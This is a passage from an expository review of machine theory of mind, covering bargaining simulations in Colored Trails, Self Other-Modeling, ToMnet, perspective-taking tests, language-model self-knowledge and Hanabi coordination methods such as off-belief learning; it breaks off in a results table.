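Predicting the rival matters more when the rival also reasons about others. In the fixed environment, second-order reasoning helped only against rivals above ToM-0, and third-order reasoning helped slightly more. Fourth-order reasoning brought no further benefit in any of the three environments.

The responder captured much of the gain. When both proposers went from ToM-0 to ToM-2 in the fixed environment, her gain rose by 6.7 points, from 21.4 to 28.1, while theirs fell from 15.0 each to 14.4. (The paper gives both 14.8 and 15.0 for a pair of ToM-0 proposers.) The three players' combined gain rose by 5.5 points. The proposers' loss is small enough to be chance, but their extra reasoning did not benefit them. Even so, neither could safely have reasoned less deeply, because a proposer that reasons less deeply than its rival loses deals. Third-order reasoning,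 by contrast, helped only the proposer that used it.

The worked offers suggest why further orders of reasoning stop helping. Ana could match Ben's offer, but to beat it she would have had to give up almost all her gain. Because chips can't be split and a player needs particular ones, players soon reach a point where a better offer isn't worth making. Extra orders also help only against rivals that reason almost as deeply. De Weerd and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates that people take between 0.5 and 1.5 steps of such reasoning on average in one-shot games, so an agent that bargains with people would seldom need a third order.

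Ficici and Pfeffer had earlier found that people reason about one another in a similar version of Colored Trails, but that more complex models of other players brought diminishing returns. The simulated agents reason without error, so de Weerd and colleagues conclude that human limitations can't be the only cause of those diminishing returns.

The simulations don't deduct points for computation. If they deducted 3 points a game for first-order reasoning, a proposer facing a ToM-0 rival would do better with a tally in the fixed environment, but first-order reasoning would still put it 19 points ahead on new boards.

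### A tally that can generalise

The ToM-0 proposer scores zero on new boards partly because its design prevents it from carrying anything over from one board to another, even the lesson that responders don't give away all their chips. A learner could pick that up from a few refusals without attributing any goals to the responder.

The same researchers had already built such a learner for *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015). In that version of Colored Trails, two players take turns making offers until one accepts or withdraws. Every game uses a new board, and neither player knows the other's goal. The ToM-0 agent sorts offers into 25 groups by how many chips it would give (0 to 4) and how many it would get (0 to 4). If its partners have accepted 220 out of 250 offers of two chips for one, it starts the next game expecting an 88% chance of success for any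 such offer, whatever the colours. In a pilot study, this was enough for agents to make mutually beneficial offers after a short learning period.

First-order reasoning had only a limited effect against this better tally. That fits the suspicion that a learner able to generalise could have closed much of the 22-point gap, but the games differ in other ways. When players take turns, a ToM-0 agent also learns from refusals and counter-offers on the current board. In the 2022 paper, de Weerd and colleagues suggest that this is at least part of why deeper reasoning helped less in the earlier game.

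Second-order reasoning helped greatly in the 2015 study because the goals were hidden and every offer revealed something about them. A first-order (ToM-1) agent rules out any goal that would make its partner's offer a bad deal for the partner. A second-order (ToM-2) agent anticipates this and can choose how much to reveal. In one example, it could choose between an offer that ruled out five of its possible goals and one that ruled out only two. Language models that bargain with hidden preferences face a similar choice.

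A fairer test would put the agent with 25 groups into the 2022 game and compare it with a ToM-1 proposer on new boards. Nobody seems to have done this or directly replicated the 2022 study. In related work, *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population* (Berends, 2024), a thesis supervised by de Weerd and Verbrugge, examines how theory of mind might evolve where interests partly conflict. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) adapts Colored Trails for language models, but pairs each model with a copy of itself and varies the available contracts rather than the order of theory of mind.

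The line between generalising and perspective-taking is unclear. A proposer using the tally could group offers by how many points the responder would gain. It would soon learn that she accepts gains and refuses losses, and against a ToM-0 rival it would do almost as well as a ToM-1 proposer. But to group the offers correctly, it would have to work out what the chips are worth to someone with her goal, which is most of what perspective-taking involves in this game. The chip counter doesn't have to do this, so the most informative comparison is between it and the ToM-1 proposer, but how much their performance differs is unknown.

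### How much novelty is too much

Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, prove a related result, which includes an upper limit on how much novelty is useful. In their model, players take turns in a game whose structure is fixed but whose final outcomes are drawn from a growing pool. Naive players treat each new situation as unrelated to earlier ones and can base their choices only on their own payoffs. Sophisticated players watch what others choose, learn which of two outcomes each player prefers, and use this knowledge in games they have never seen.

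Learning the other player's preferences takes far less experience than learning each game separately. If two players have two moves each, every game has four possible outcomes. Drawing those outcomes from a pool of 100 gives 100^4, or 100 million, possible games, but an agent has to learn the other player's preference for only 4,950 pairs of outcomes.

A new outcome joins the pool after a number of games roughly equal to the pool's size raised to a power α, so a lower α means new outcomes arrive sooner. With two moves per turn, sophisticated players who make the best use of what they learn eventually take over the population if α is between 1 and 3. They keep their advantage in this range even if thinking carries a small penalty. Above 3, naive players have time to see most of the games and may catch up. Below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn the others' preferences, so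 sophistication no longer has a clear advantage. *Applying "theory of mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2017) develops the argument further and combines it with experiments.

Colored Trails shows no such upper limit because the ToM-1 proposer can read the responder's goal from the board instead of having to learn it. Robalino and Robson's result is more relevant to an agent that must infer what others want from their behaviour. But it doesn't settle the question about generalisation, because their naive players have much the same handicap as the ToM-0 proposer.

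### Rivals who reason alike

The simulated proposers are also unusually easy for one another to predict. They see the same offers and responses and learn from them in the same way, so their beliefs are identical. When a ToM-1 proposer imagines itself in a ToM-0 rival's position, it predicts the rival's reasoning exactly and can be wrong only about random choices between equally good offers. Egocentric projection does no harm here because the rival knows what the proposer knows. The responder always takes the best deal available, and no agent makes mistakes or expects others to.

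An earlier study of competitive games by the same researchers, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), relaxed one of these conditions. Agents assumed that their opponents learned at the same speed as they did, which was often false. In rock-paper-scissors this did little harm, and ToM-1 agents still usually beat ToM-0 opponents. It mattered more in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where every move loses to two others. ToM-1 agents did especially badly there against opponents that remembered only the previous game. These opponents chose at random between two equally good moves, but the ToM-1 agents expected a single best move and were wrong about half the time.

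An "unpredictable" environment can therefore be good or bad for perspective-taking, depending on what is unpredictable. On a new board, a tally of a rival's past choices stops being useful, but a consistent rival is as easy to simulate as before. If the rival chooses at random, simulation doesn't work either. The 2022 experiment varied only how new the situation was.

The competitive games showed the same diminishing returns as the bargaining. ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents clearly beat opponents one order below them, but ToM-3 agents won by only a small margin. In rock-paper-scissors, the result between a ToM-4 and a ToM-3 agent depended mainly on which learned faster. Three moves might have been too few for deeper reasoning to help, so the researchers also tried a five-move version in which each move still loses to exactly one other. The ToM-3 agents' margin stayed small.

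Theory of mind also helped in a cooperative game. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had a sender show a receiver where to go on a 3 by 3 grid, using only the movements of the sender's own token. Two ToM-0 agents failed an average of 771 times before they could communicate every goal. The average was 49 with a ToM-1 receiver, but 139 when the sender was also ToM-1, because cooperating agents can misjudge each other's order of theory of mind.

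De Weerd and colleagues think predictability explains why higher orders of theory of mind tend to help more in competition than in cooperation. A tally of past moves is good enough with partners, who try to be predictable, but not against competitors, who try to be hard to predict. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and none of these studies varied a player's wish to be predictable while holding the rest of the game fixed.

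People are harder to simulate than copies of oneself. They can reason at second order in Colored Trails, and in the 2015 study they did so without prompting when their partner was a ToM-2 agent. But an agent can't assume that they will always take the best deal. The survey *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) compares two programs that bargained with people in a version where players could first reveal their goals. One followed the game-theoretic equilibrium and did not significantly outperform people in either role. The other, SIGAL, used machine learning to predict how people would respond, and outperformed them in both. Its designers fitted it to data from people playing on two boards, so its success shows that an accurate model of people helps on familiar boards, but not whether it would help on new ones.

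## Predicting others from one's own policy

On a new board, an agent has no record of how others play there, but it can predict their moves using its own policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. It runs that policy from another agent's position and predicts that the other agent will make the move the policy selects.

People seem to predict others from their own viewpoint by default, and they often assume that others share too much of it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a 1990 study in which people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers could not set aside their own knowledge of the tune. The designer of an artificial agent decides what changes and what stays the same when the agent takes another's position.

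### Running one's own network from the other's side

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built the idea into a neural network and called the method Self Other-Modeling. Two players move around a grid that both can see completely. Each has a goal that the other doesn't know. They cannot communicate, and their rewards depend on both goals.

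A player's network takes three inputs: the state of the grid from that player's position (s), the player's own goal (z), and its current guess at the other's goal (z̃). It outputs a probability π for each possible action a. To interpret the other's moves, the player runs the same network with the same weights θ, but swaps the inputs:

- its own move: π(a | s_self, z_self, z̃_other; θ)
- the other's move: π(a | s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

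The guess starts with equal weight on every possible goal. Each time the other moves, the player adjusts the guess so that the observed move becomes more likely:

z̃_other ← z̃_other − 0.1 × gradient of [−log π(observed move | s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)]

The player usually makes ten such adjustments per move. The weights change only after a game, in response to the reward. Learning to act better therefore also improves the player's model of the other player, without adding parameters.

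Suppose Ben takes a step, and he could be after red, green or blue coins. From his position, Ana's network would take that step 60% of the time if its goal were red, 30% if green and 10% if blue. Each adjustment then shifts her guess towards red. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would give her exactly these percentages as her belief. A Self Other-Modeling player instead passes only its top guess to the part of the network that chooses its next move, so that part can't distinguish 60% confidence in red from 99%. As the museum example showed, an agent that knows when it is guessing can make better decisions.

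The swap also involves a small egocentric projection. The player uses its own true goal as the other player's guess about that goal, as if the other player had already worked it out, even though the other player has had little chance to do so early in a game.

### What the inferred goal was worth

Raileanu and colleagues compared their player with three alternatives and with an oracle version that was given the other player's true goal. One alternative had no model of the other player. Two learned to predict that player's next action, one through an extra output of the same network and one with a separate network, but neither inferred a goal.

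In the coin game, the grid holds four coins in each of three colours, and each player has a secret colour. Both players get the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins they have collected in one player's colour, plus the square for the other player's colour, minus the square for the third colour. If they have two coins in each player's colour and none in the third, one more coin in the partner's colour raises the reward from 8 to 13, while one in the third colour lowers it to 7.

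The Self Other-Modeling player collected clearly more coins in its partner's colour than in the third colour, while the three alternatives collected about the same number of both. Two of those alternatives predicted their partner's actions. They got the next move right about half the time, out of five possible moves, but this did not help them tell useful coins from harmful ones. Only the oracle player collected as many coins in its partner's colour as in its own.

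In the competitive recipe game, each player must collect three items, and the recipes overlap so that only one player can finish. A player who needs two suns and a star should prioritise the star if the rival needs two stars and a moon, but the suns if the rival needs two bolts of lightning and a sun. The Self Other-Modeling player won about 75–80% of games against each of the three alternatives, which won 15–20%. It lost to the oracle player by a large margin.

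In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal. Self Other-Modeling was still best on average, but its lead over the two action predictors was smaller. A player can use its own policy to interpret another player walking to a goal only after it has learned to walk to goals itself, so each player had to learn both roles first. Players also took longer to identify the other's goal, which left less time to use that information.

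Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game. By this standard, the player identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of games. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct guesses came within the first five steps.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reusing one's own policy, because the Self Other-Modeling player also represents the other's goal explicitly, which none of the alternatives does. A separate network trained to infer goals from behaviour might have performed equally well. The players were also alike by design. In the recipe game, for example, the Self Other-Modeling player started from a trained copy of the network that had no model of the other, so at first it had much in common with one of its rivals. Raileanu and colleagues left unfamiliar partners, and partners unlike the player, for future work.

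### A colleague who avoids stairs

An example shows what can go wrong when the two differ. Ana sees Ben leave the station and then loses sight of him. He is equally likely to be going to the museum or to a café. Stairs lead straight to the museum. A level path leads to the café and, by a longer route, to the museum. As before, finding him is worth 10 to Ana, missing him is worth 0, and going home is worth 6.

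Ana would take the stairs 90% of the time if she were going to the museum, and the level path 90% of the time if she were going to the café. Ben takes the level path. Using her own policy, she concludes he has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% chance of going to the café. But Ben has a bad knee and takes the level path 90% of the time wherever he is going, so his choice is not evidence of where he is going.

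| What Ana assumes about Ben | Chance of the level path if he is going to the museum | Her belief that he is going to the café | Payoff she expects at the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses as she would | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| There is a 50% chance that he avoids stairs | 50% | 64% | 6.4 |
| He avoids stairs | 90% | 50% | 5 |

If she relies on her own policy, she goes to the café expecting 9 and gets 5 on average, which is less than the 6 she would have had by going home. Her error grows if Ben passes a second staircase with the same choice of routes and avoids that too, because her belief rises to 99% while the true chance is still 50%. Adjusting the guess more times would not help a Self Other-Modeling player either, because its goal input cannot represent a bad knee. It can explain what Ben does only by changing its guess about his destination.

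Some differences between one's own policy and another agent's do not affect the inferred goal. Suppose Ben stops to check his phone half the time, wherever he is going. This halves the probability of the level path for both destinations. Their ratio is still nine to one, and Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio. Inferring a goal from one's own policy requires that the other's choices depend on the goal in the way one's own would. Predicting the next action also requires knowing what the other would do with that goal in the new situation.

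### Learning from many others

Ana could avoid the mistake if she had watched many people leave the station and seen where they ended up. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet on this kind of experience. ToMnet only observes, so it has no policy of its own to project. One part summarises how an agent behaved in past games, another summarises the current game so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. Training on many agents teaches the network how agents tend to behave, and the summaries capture what is particular to one of them.

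One experiment closely resembles the problem with the stairs. The agents preferred different objects, and a fifth of them received a large penalty for every step. The penalty had the same effect as Ben's knee, because these agents usually took whatever was closest. When ToMnet was shown an agent walking a long way to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object instead, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again.

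ToMnet also learned to predict agents that a sighted planner could hardly have understood by introspection. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred which kind an agent was from its past behaviour and predicted, for instance, that a blind agent would walk until it hit a wall and then turn. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that followed the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left.

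ToMnet also passed a grid version of the Maxi test. An agent saw its preferred object and then left to complete another task, and sometimes the objects swapped places while it was away. ToMnet was shown every swap, but it predicted that an agent too far away to notice would return to the old location, even when ToMnet had been trained without any swaps. However, it did not sharply distinguish swaps the agent could see from those it could not, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent.

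This approach's weakness is its dependence on the training population. In the simplest experiment, the agents moved at random, and the kinds of agent differed in how strongly each individual favoured particular moves. ToMnet predicted new individuals best when they belonged to the kind it had trained on. Training on a mixture of two kinds helped it predict both. ToMnet never acts, so these results don't show how much its predictions would help a decision-maker.

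### New scenes

Another way to handle Ben's knee is with a planner that still assumes people choose efficient routes but treats the effort each route takes them as unknown. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared such a planner with a version of ToMnet on scenes that differed from those in training.

AGENT is a benchmark of short 3D animations based on experiments with infants. Each test first shows a model a character moving towards objects, past obstacles such as walls and ramps. It then shows a new video of the same character behaving either consistently or oddly, for example by going to the object it likes less. The model is correct if it rates the odd video as more surprising than the consistent one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

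The planner, BIPaCK, recreates each scene in a physics simulator. It finds object values and movement costs that would make the character's past routes sensible, then uses them to plan a route through the new scene. It measures surprise as the distance between that route and the one the character actually takes. The learned model, ToMnet-G, predicts the route directly with a neural network.

| What the models trained on | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
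|---|---|---|
| Every type of trial | 90% | 96% |
| All but one type of trial within a scenario | 65% | 94% |
| All but one of the four scenarios | 71% | 94% |

An individual human observer scored 91%. The two models scored similarly on familiar types of trial, but on unfamiliar types the learned model's score fell by 19 to 25 points, compared with 2 for the planner.

In the odd version of one type of trial, the character passes straight through a solid wall. When Shu and colleagues left this type out of training but kept the other trials about efficient movement, ToMnet-G was right on only 5% of the wall trials, far below chance, while BIPaCK was right on all of them. ToMnet-G had probably learned to expect straight lines rather than efficient routes, because the efficient route was close to a straight line in most of the trials it trained on.

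BIPaCK needed a lot of help from its designers, who gave it a physics simulator and the assumption that characters pursue objects. Both models also received the true positions of everything in the scene. BIPaCK sometimes misjudged the effort an action takes, predicting that a character would walk around a low wall that the character in fact jumped over. Its accuracy on that type of trial fell to between 75% and 85%. The comparison supports building in how agents plan, at least when the designers know the physics. It does not show that the predictor should use its own preferences, since BIPaCK infers the character's preferences from scratch.

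### Training on oneself

ToMnet could learn to report what agents believed only because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on the agents' own belief reports. Outside a simulation, nobody has such data about others. An agent does have access to its own beliefs, and Bianco and Ognibene (2022) used these instead in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*. They worked with simulated agents on a grid, not physical robots.

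The agent searches for a target among three identical-looking distractors. It sees only the 5 by 5 area around it and keeps an explicit probability for each possible target location. A separate network takes the agent's movements as input and learns to predict which object it is looking for, what it will do next and what it believes. The agent uses this network to interpret others, rather than running its own planner from their position. Its own behaviour is used only to train the network.

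Belief training improved predictions of the target, mostly by small amounts. After training on 25 maps, accuracy was 69.5% with belief training and 67.6% without. The gain was larger when the observed agent had all three distractors in view but had not yet found the target. In those cases, accuracy after 15 maps was 58.2% with belief training and 51.1% without. With only five maps, belief training lowered overall accuracy from 61.5% to 59.3%.

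Bianco and Ognibene then tested the network on agents that decide differently. They cut the number of possible futures the planner samples before each move from 250 to 25, which made some searches take up to four times as long. With 120 training maps, accuracy was 68.5%, down from 71.5%, and belief training no longer made a measurable difference. The small drop is encouraging, but these agents had the same vision, task and planning method as the observer and differed only in planning less well.

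### Literal viewpoints

The simplest thing to work out about another agent is what it can see. In experiments with chimpanzees, a subordinate animal got more food when a dominant one could not see the food. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) turned this contest into a grid game in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The learning agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see.

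After 20 million training steps, the best agent took unwatched food 93.4% of the time and left watched food alone 99.3% of the time. But the dominant agent stood still and did not learn, so a geometric rule based on its position and the direction it faced was enough to solve the task. Labash and colleagues call their agent's skill "level 0" because the chimpanzees, unlike the agent, had needed no training on the task.

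They also found that when a network only had to judge whether the dominant could see the food, it learned much faster from a fixed map than from a view centred on the agent. When the agent also had to walk to the food, only agents that both saw and moved relative to their own position did well.

In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had small physical robots play hide-and-seek. The hider used one network to predict the image the seeker would see if the hider followed a given route, and a second network to predict from that image whether the seeker would catch the hider. In simulation, these predictions of capture were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a version that predicted the hider's own future view and 76.4% for one that predicted capture directly from the hider's starting view and planned route.

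Some of the advantage came from how the network represented the planned route. When the researchers replaced its image of the route with a list of numbers, the hider still predicted the seeker's view, but accuracy dropped to 83.0%. The scores measure how well the hider predicted capture, not how often it escaped. The seeker always followed one fixed strategy, and the hider's training data included what the seeker had actually seen, so the hider did not need to assume that the seeker was like itself.

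Those systems were small networks built for one game. Much more general models still have trouble working out what another agent sees. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers 24 models that process both images and text. On average, they recognised 90.4% of the time that agents in different positions see different things. Working out what the other agent sees also requires mental rotation. Sixteen of the models were better than chance at rotation alone but not at working out the other agent's view. These sixteen seem to have had both skills but been unable to combine them.

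### Models of others without a model of oneself

Recent language models raise the separate question of whether an agent has to understand its own mind before it can understand others. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) tested this with 28 language models. Prompts can make a language model simulate a character step by step, but in this test the models had to decide for themselves what to consider.

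Each model plays on a team of two. It reads a story in which players put objects into containers, move them, and enter or leave the room. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container for one point. Before that player answers, the model can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. The model should tell its teammate about a change the teammate missed, and it should ask if it left the room while others stayed.

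When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The best recent models matched or outperformed the human participants at judging what others knew, though there were only ten participants and Ackerman advises against fine comparisons. No model did notably better than chance at judging its own knowledge. When the models could reason first, several recent ones also reached human level at judging their own knowledge.

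In one story, a player puts an apple in a box and GPT-5 then leaves the room, while three others stay. When GPT-5 had to act immediately, it chose to pass, as if the apple must still be there. When it could reason first, it noted that the others might have moved the apple and asked its teammate.

Ackerman examined seven of the more capable models further, again without letting them reason. They averaged 89.3% at recognising whether a teammate who had missed a change needed to be told, but 53.2% at recognising whether they needed to ask for information themselves. Five scored exactly 50% on the second measure, as a model that never asks would. The models were also less reliable about others when a teammate had left the room but still held a correct belief. They often accepted a penalty to tell the teammate something it already believed, and averaged 64.3% on the task that included such cases.

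In a near-oracle condition, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The average for the models' own knowledge rose to 91.9%, and the 64.3% rose to 97.4%. These models could therefore choose the right action once they were told who knew what. Most of the seven weakest models gained little from the list, so they also had trouble choosing the action.

The scoring leaves some doubt about the self-knowledge result. Asking a truthful teammate yields a net gain of 0.5 points after the half-point deduction. Passing earns one point if the apple is still in the box, so it is the better choice when the model thinks this is more than 50% likely. A model that passes may therefore be making a reasonable bet. But Ackerman also asked six of the models directly, with no points at stake, whether they and their teammate knew for certain what the container held. They were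 right 61.5% of the time about themselves and 95.0% of the time about their teammate.

A second difference between the tasks, which is harder to dismiss, is that the story describes the changes the teammate missed but cannot describe those the model missed. To judge itself, a model has to consider events the text leaves out, and it may find this difficult whoever the question is about. A story in which the model and its teammate leave together would help separate the two explanations, because the model would then have to consider unseen events for its teammate too.

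Even with that doubt, the results fit poorly with the idea that these models predict others by projecting their own state of knowledge. If a model did this, and wrongly treated itself as still knowing what was in the box after leaving the room, it should make the same mistake about a teammate who leaves. The models rarely made that mistake about teammates. Among models that acted without reasoning, self-knowledge scores also did not correlate with scores on any other task. Language models learn from text in which many people describe many others, which is closer to ToMnet's training than to Self Other-Modeling. They may still project in other ways, and negotiation experiments have measured how much they attribute their own preferences to a partner.

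The results don't count against Self Other-Modeling, because running one's own policy requires no knowledge of one's own mind. Without ever having thought about her knees, Ana can imagine herself at the station and find that she would take the stairs. She needs self-knowledge to correct her prediction about Ben, because unless she recognises that her indifference to stairs is a fact about her, she has no reason to ask whether he shares it.

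## Hanabi: inferring hidden cards from a partner's hints

In Ackerman's test, language models judged a teammate's knowledge better than their own. The cooperative card game Hanabi requires both judgements on every turn, because players see everyone's cards except their own. Each player can see what the others need to know, but relies on the others' hints to learn about their own hand.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and regains one by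 discarding a card or playing a 5. The team also has three lives and loses one whenever a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

Suppose the green stack is at 1, and Ben points to one of Ana's cards and says it is green. Ana sees no green cards in his hand or among the discards, so her card is one of the nine remaining greens, of which only the two 2s can be played next. If she takes the hint literally, the chance that her card is playable is 22%. If she and Ben have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, she can be certain that it is. Such an agreement is a convention, a shared rule for what an action or message means, which outsiders may not know.

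### A finesse

Now Ana, Ben and Carla take turns in that order, and they share the convention that a colour hint means "play this card". The red stack is at 1. Ana sees that Carla holds a red 3 and that Ben's newest card is a red 2. Ana tells Carla which of Carla's cards is red.

Ben can see that Carla's card is a 3. If nothing changes before her turn, she will play it and the team will lose a life. Ana can see this too, so Ben considers what she might know that would make the hint sensible. The hint makes sense if someone plays a red 2 before Carla's turn, and only Ben plays before her. He concludes that he must be holding a red 2, which by another common convention is the newest card in his hand that nobody has given a hint about. He plays it unseen and Carla follows with the 3, so the team scores two points from one hint, a move players call a finesse.

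Ben has to reason about what Ana knows. Ana has to reason at second order, by predicting what Ben will think she knows. If she predicts wrongly, her hint will lose the team a life.

Ben's conclusion also depends on how much he trusts Ana. Say he starts with a 5% chance that his newest card is a red 2. If it is, Ana would give this hint half the time. If it isn't, she would give it only by mistake. With a mistake rate of 1%, the chance that the card is a red 2 rises to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or 72%. With a mistake rate of 5%, it rises only to 34%, and he should probably leave the card alone.

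Most planning and learning methods miss this play because they change one player's behaviour at a time, as Hu, Sokota and colleagues explain in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022). Carla misplays if only Ana changes, and Ben plays unknown cards for no reason if only he does. Their planner instead searches for pairs of unusual actions. Both players use the information they share to calculate which pair would raise the expected score most. Ana carries out her half if the cards she sees make it worthwhile. When Ben sees an action that never occurs in normal play, he responds with his half. This was the first method to produce finesses in Hanabi.

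Recent language models can write programs that complete some finesses when the models are given written conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that play Hanabi, and counted finesses in three-player games, where the opportunity arises on fewer than one turn in 200. Without conventions, the programs by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of the available finesses. When the models had a description of the H-Group conventions, which many human players use, their programs completed 32% and 43%, respectively.

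### Private conventions

Agents that train together develop their own conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. This may begin by accident, but if it works a few times, training reinforces it in both agents. Another pair might settle on "red", or on the rightmost card.

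Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tested twelve agents in two-player Hanabi, each trained only with copies of itself. The agents averaged 24.0 points with those copies, 2.5 with one another and 0.8 with a bot that imitates human players. Their inferences were accurate for the partners they had trained with, but unfamiliar partners meant something else by their hints, so the same inferences made the agents confidently play the wrong cards.

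An earlier remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from basing conventions on labels that are interchangeable under the rules, such as colours. This prevents a hint of "blue" from having a private meaning that "red" lacks. Separately trained Other-Play agents averaged 21.8 points with one another, but only 8.6 with the human-like bot. Agents can still form other arbitrary conventions, such as using number hints to mean "play" and colour hints to mean something else.

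### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues' own method has agents interpret past actions using a deliberately false assumption. They illustrate it with a small game in which Ana sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Ben tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Ana can use a lamp to signal without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a screen so that Ben sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Ben can decline to guess and take 0.5 points.

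Agents that train together use the lamp and earn 10. "On" comes to mean cat in some training runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs earn or lose 10 depending on whether their meanings happen to match.

In off-belief learning, Ben interprets the lamp as if Ana had acted at random. A random Ana would switch it on equally often for a cat and a dog, so he learns nothing from it and takes the 0.5. Ana anticipates this, so the lamp is worth 0.5 to her. Ending the game is worth 1 and removing the screen is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the screen. Every training run reaches the same solution.

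Ordinary level-k reasoning fails here because it treats the partner's future actions as random too. If Ben picked one of his three options at random after seeing the animal, removing the screen would be worth (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3 − 5, or about −4.8, so Ana would end the game for 1 point. Off-belief learning treats only past actions as random and assumes that future play will be competent.

For a history h of everything a player has observed, the value of an action a is

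Q(a | h) = average, over hidden cards drawn from P(cards | h, past actions from π0), of [reward for a + later rewards if everyone follows π1]

Here π0 is the policy that supposedly produced the past, and π1 is the policy the agent is learning. In Hanabi, training goes as follows:

1. Let random players play many games, and train a network to estimate a player's hidden cards from what that player has observed.
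2. Start training the new policy. At each decision, replace the player's real hand with one drawn from that network.
3. Simulate the chosen action with the substitute hand, let the partner respond using the current version of the new policy, and learn from the resulting reward.
4. When training is complete, use the new policy as π0 and repeat the process for the next level.

The substitute hand prevents agents from forming private conventions. Suppose Ben hints "blue" and Ana tries playing her leftmost card. Her reward depends on a substitute hand that matches the literal hint but is otherwise random, so the leftmost card usually isn't playable and she never learns to treat "blue" as a signal to play it.

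A level-1 agent therefore uses only literal information, such as which cards are green. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. A level-2 agent assumes its partner has been playing like a level-1 agent, which tends to share useful facts. If that partner points out a green card, the probability that the card is playable is higher than the literal 22%. Conventions therefore return, but they develop from the same starting point in every run. Hu and colleagues prove that each π0 leads to a single π1, although in practice training errors still cause small differences.

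| Two-player agent | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a bot imitating people | With a bot that hints by number | With a bot that hints by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with itself | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Level-k reasoning | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
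| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 |

The level-1 agent scores almost 21 without conventions, so literal information and good planning account for most of the points in this game. Three more levels add about 3 points, both with itself and with the human-like bot. But with the bot that hints by number, the score peaks at level 2 and then falls, which suggests that the later inferences don't fit how that bot plays. (Other-Play's 22.8 with this bot is flattering, because the bot is itself an Other-Play agent.)

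Off-belief agents also can't pick up a new convention during a game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent keeps interpreting its partner's moves through the old assumption, whatever the two have established since.

Hayler and colleagues also gave the lamp game to language models. Playing Ana's part, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning of the lamp was inherently better, but took "on" to usually mean cat. Playing Ben's part, GPT-5.2 took dog to be the natural meaning, and the team lost 10 points. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the screen in about 5% of games instead of about 75%. It apparently expected its copy to find the same convention natural, but in the remaining games it switched on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so the signal no longer distinguished a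 cat from a dog. A short warning against arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the screen consistently.

### Writing the beliefs down

Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, tested giving a language model the players' beliefs instead of leaving it to work them out. They supplied belief graphs, which record what each player knows about the cards and what one player thinks another believes. They wrote six Hanabi scenarios, each with one correct action. Five were too easy to show much difference between conditions. In the sixth, which resembles Carla's position in the finesse, a partner gives a hint about a card that the model must not play yet, because another card has to be played first.

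| Model | What it received | Correct on the finesse scenario | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Correct graph | 80% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | No graph | 10% | 20 |
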